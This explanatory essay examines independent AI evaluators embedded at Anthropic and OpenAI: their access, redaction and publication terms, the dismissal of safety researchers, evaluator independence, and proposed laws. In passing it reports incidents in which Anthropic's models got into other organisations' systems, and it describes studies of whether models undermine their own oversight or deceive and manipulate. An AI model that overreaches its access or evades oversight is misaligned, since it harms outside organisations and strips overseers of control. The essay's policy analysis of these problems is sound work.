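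Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. She also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She would prefer evaluators to investigate the major questions themselves and produce new evidence. The November study took this approach, but the redactions kept most of its best evidence from the scientists she wants to involve. A company could partly solve this by letting a second evaluator examine the same evidence in confidence.

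### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that included a veto.

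Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. Kalkar and colleagues point out that Anthropic helped Accenture set up its evaluation practice, which makes Accenture less independent than a non-profit.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

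Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their part. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether training encourages such behaviour and whether it occurs when staff use the models internally. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks on site. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, which means challenging the developer's own evidence rather than only retesting the model.

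In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues discuss seven questions that such an agreement has to settle: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. The table compares the two companies' terms with some of the paper's recommendations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Charnock and colleagues recommend |
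|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Equal to that of staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | A specific subject for each assessor | At least model alignment, and the monitoring and permissions of AI agents used internally |
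| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | A narrow right to redact sensitive information |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Assessors publish independently | A detailed report at least every quarter, stating whether redactions affect the conclusions |

Duration and access are the most important differences. A team that leaves after six weeks can't repeat its tests when the company later changes a model or repairs a fault. But OpenAI's narrower scopes have an advantage, because four specialised groups may examine their subjects more thoroughly than six people covering a whole company.

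A company can reasonably ask to delay publication of a report, for example when the report describes a security hole the company hasn't yet closed. But if the delay lasts until after the next model's release, customers learn about the problem too late to take it into account. A fixed limit on delays would prevent this.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company hide the worst findings. If a developer insists on one, the evaluator should at least have the right to announce that the developer withdrew.

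### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot by talking to its staff. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to reveal more in informal conversations than through official channels, including concerns they haven't raised with their managers. They list this openness as a risk to the company's secrets, but it is also one of the main reasons to have evaluators on site.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

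The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the information goes to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying nothing, and the evaluator then sees less than it is entitled to under the contract.

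OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, published about five weeks later, cover discussions with employees. Clear rules would help both sides. They could list what staff must not share, allow everything else, and require OpenAI to tell the evaluator if it disciplines an employee for talking to them.

### Independence, scope, depth and authority

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can be close to a company in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

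People also move between developers and the organizations that check them. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he is joining METR because competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety and because the public can't see what happens inside. Someone with his experience knows where to look for problems, but may also share former colleagues' assumptions or be reluctant to embarrass them. American bank supervision rules restrict the opposite move, barring some senior examiners from paid work for banks they examined until a year after they leave the job.

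METR's finding that an Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. But readers can't tell from published criticism which problems METR and Anthropic both missed. Using several evaluators with different methods, as OpenAI does, reduces the risk of shared oversights, although the field is so small that METR works with both companies.

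The new arrangements let evaluators study training, internal use and the developer's own tests as well as the finished model. But the arrangements concentrate on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluators to examine everyday uses too, such as software that screens job applicants. An employer can learn very little from METR's work at Anthropic about whether a hiring tool built on Claude treats applicants fairly.

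Evaluators have deeper access than before but limited time to use it. After several incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Six people each working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. Evaluators therefore have to sample, or use AI models that may make the same mistakes as the models they are checking.

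Even so, a small team can have a large effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Staff found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, which hadn't yet found anything itself. The company looked again because it had promised to show METR its evidence.

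Evaluators have the least influence over what happens after they report a problem. Publication can embarrass a company into acting, but the company still decides whether to release or keep using a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings, take serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body, and then publish which recommendations they will adopt. OpenAI's protocols also cover oversight and dispute resolution.

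### Does voluntary access leave the developer in charge?

The argument for the current arrangements is that they already provide some outside assessment. OpenAI accepted four outside assessors in November 2026 although no law required it to, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations they plan. Voluntary work also gives evaluators practice and lets lawmakers see which terms are workable. A government that waited for perfect terms would learn much less in the meantime about what happens inside these companies.

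Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If a developer can replace a strong promise with a weaker one within about two months, outsiders can't rely on keeping the access it grants today.

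Kalkar and colleagues also warn that if people come to think of independent evaluation as something that happens inside AI companies on the companies' terms, evaluators may gradually adopt the companies' view of which questions matter. Gyges objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who also work inside the firms they oversee. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because their powers come from the law.

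Both arguments are sound, because they are about different questions. The arrangements have already given the public information it wouldn't otherwise have, including METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. But they work only while a developer wants them to, and a developer is most likely to change its mind when an evaluator has found something serious or a rival is about to overtake it.

Voluntary access also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. An evaluator's records can end up in court. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Only developers that let evaluators in take on this risk, which Charnock and colleagues warn could discourage companies from taking part.

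A legal duty would remove that advantage. The Illinois audits will remove it only in part, because they check compliance, and the EU code binds only its signatories. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo a catastrophic risk assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. SB 813, a law California passed in September, lets the state certify such organisations but doesn't require developers to use one.

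Licensing is meant to ensure that evaluators are competent, and a duty to accept them is meant to prevent developers from turning them away. Developers could still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator, so a law would also need to specify who makes the choice.
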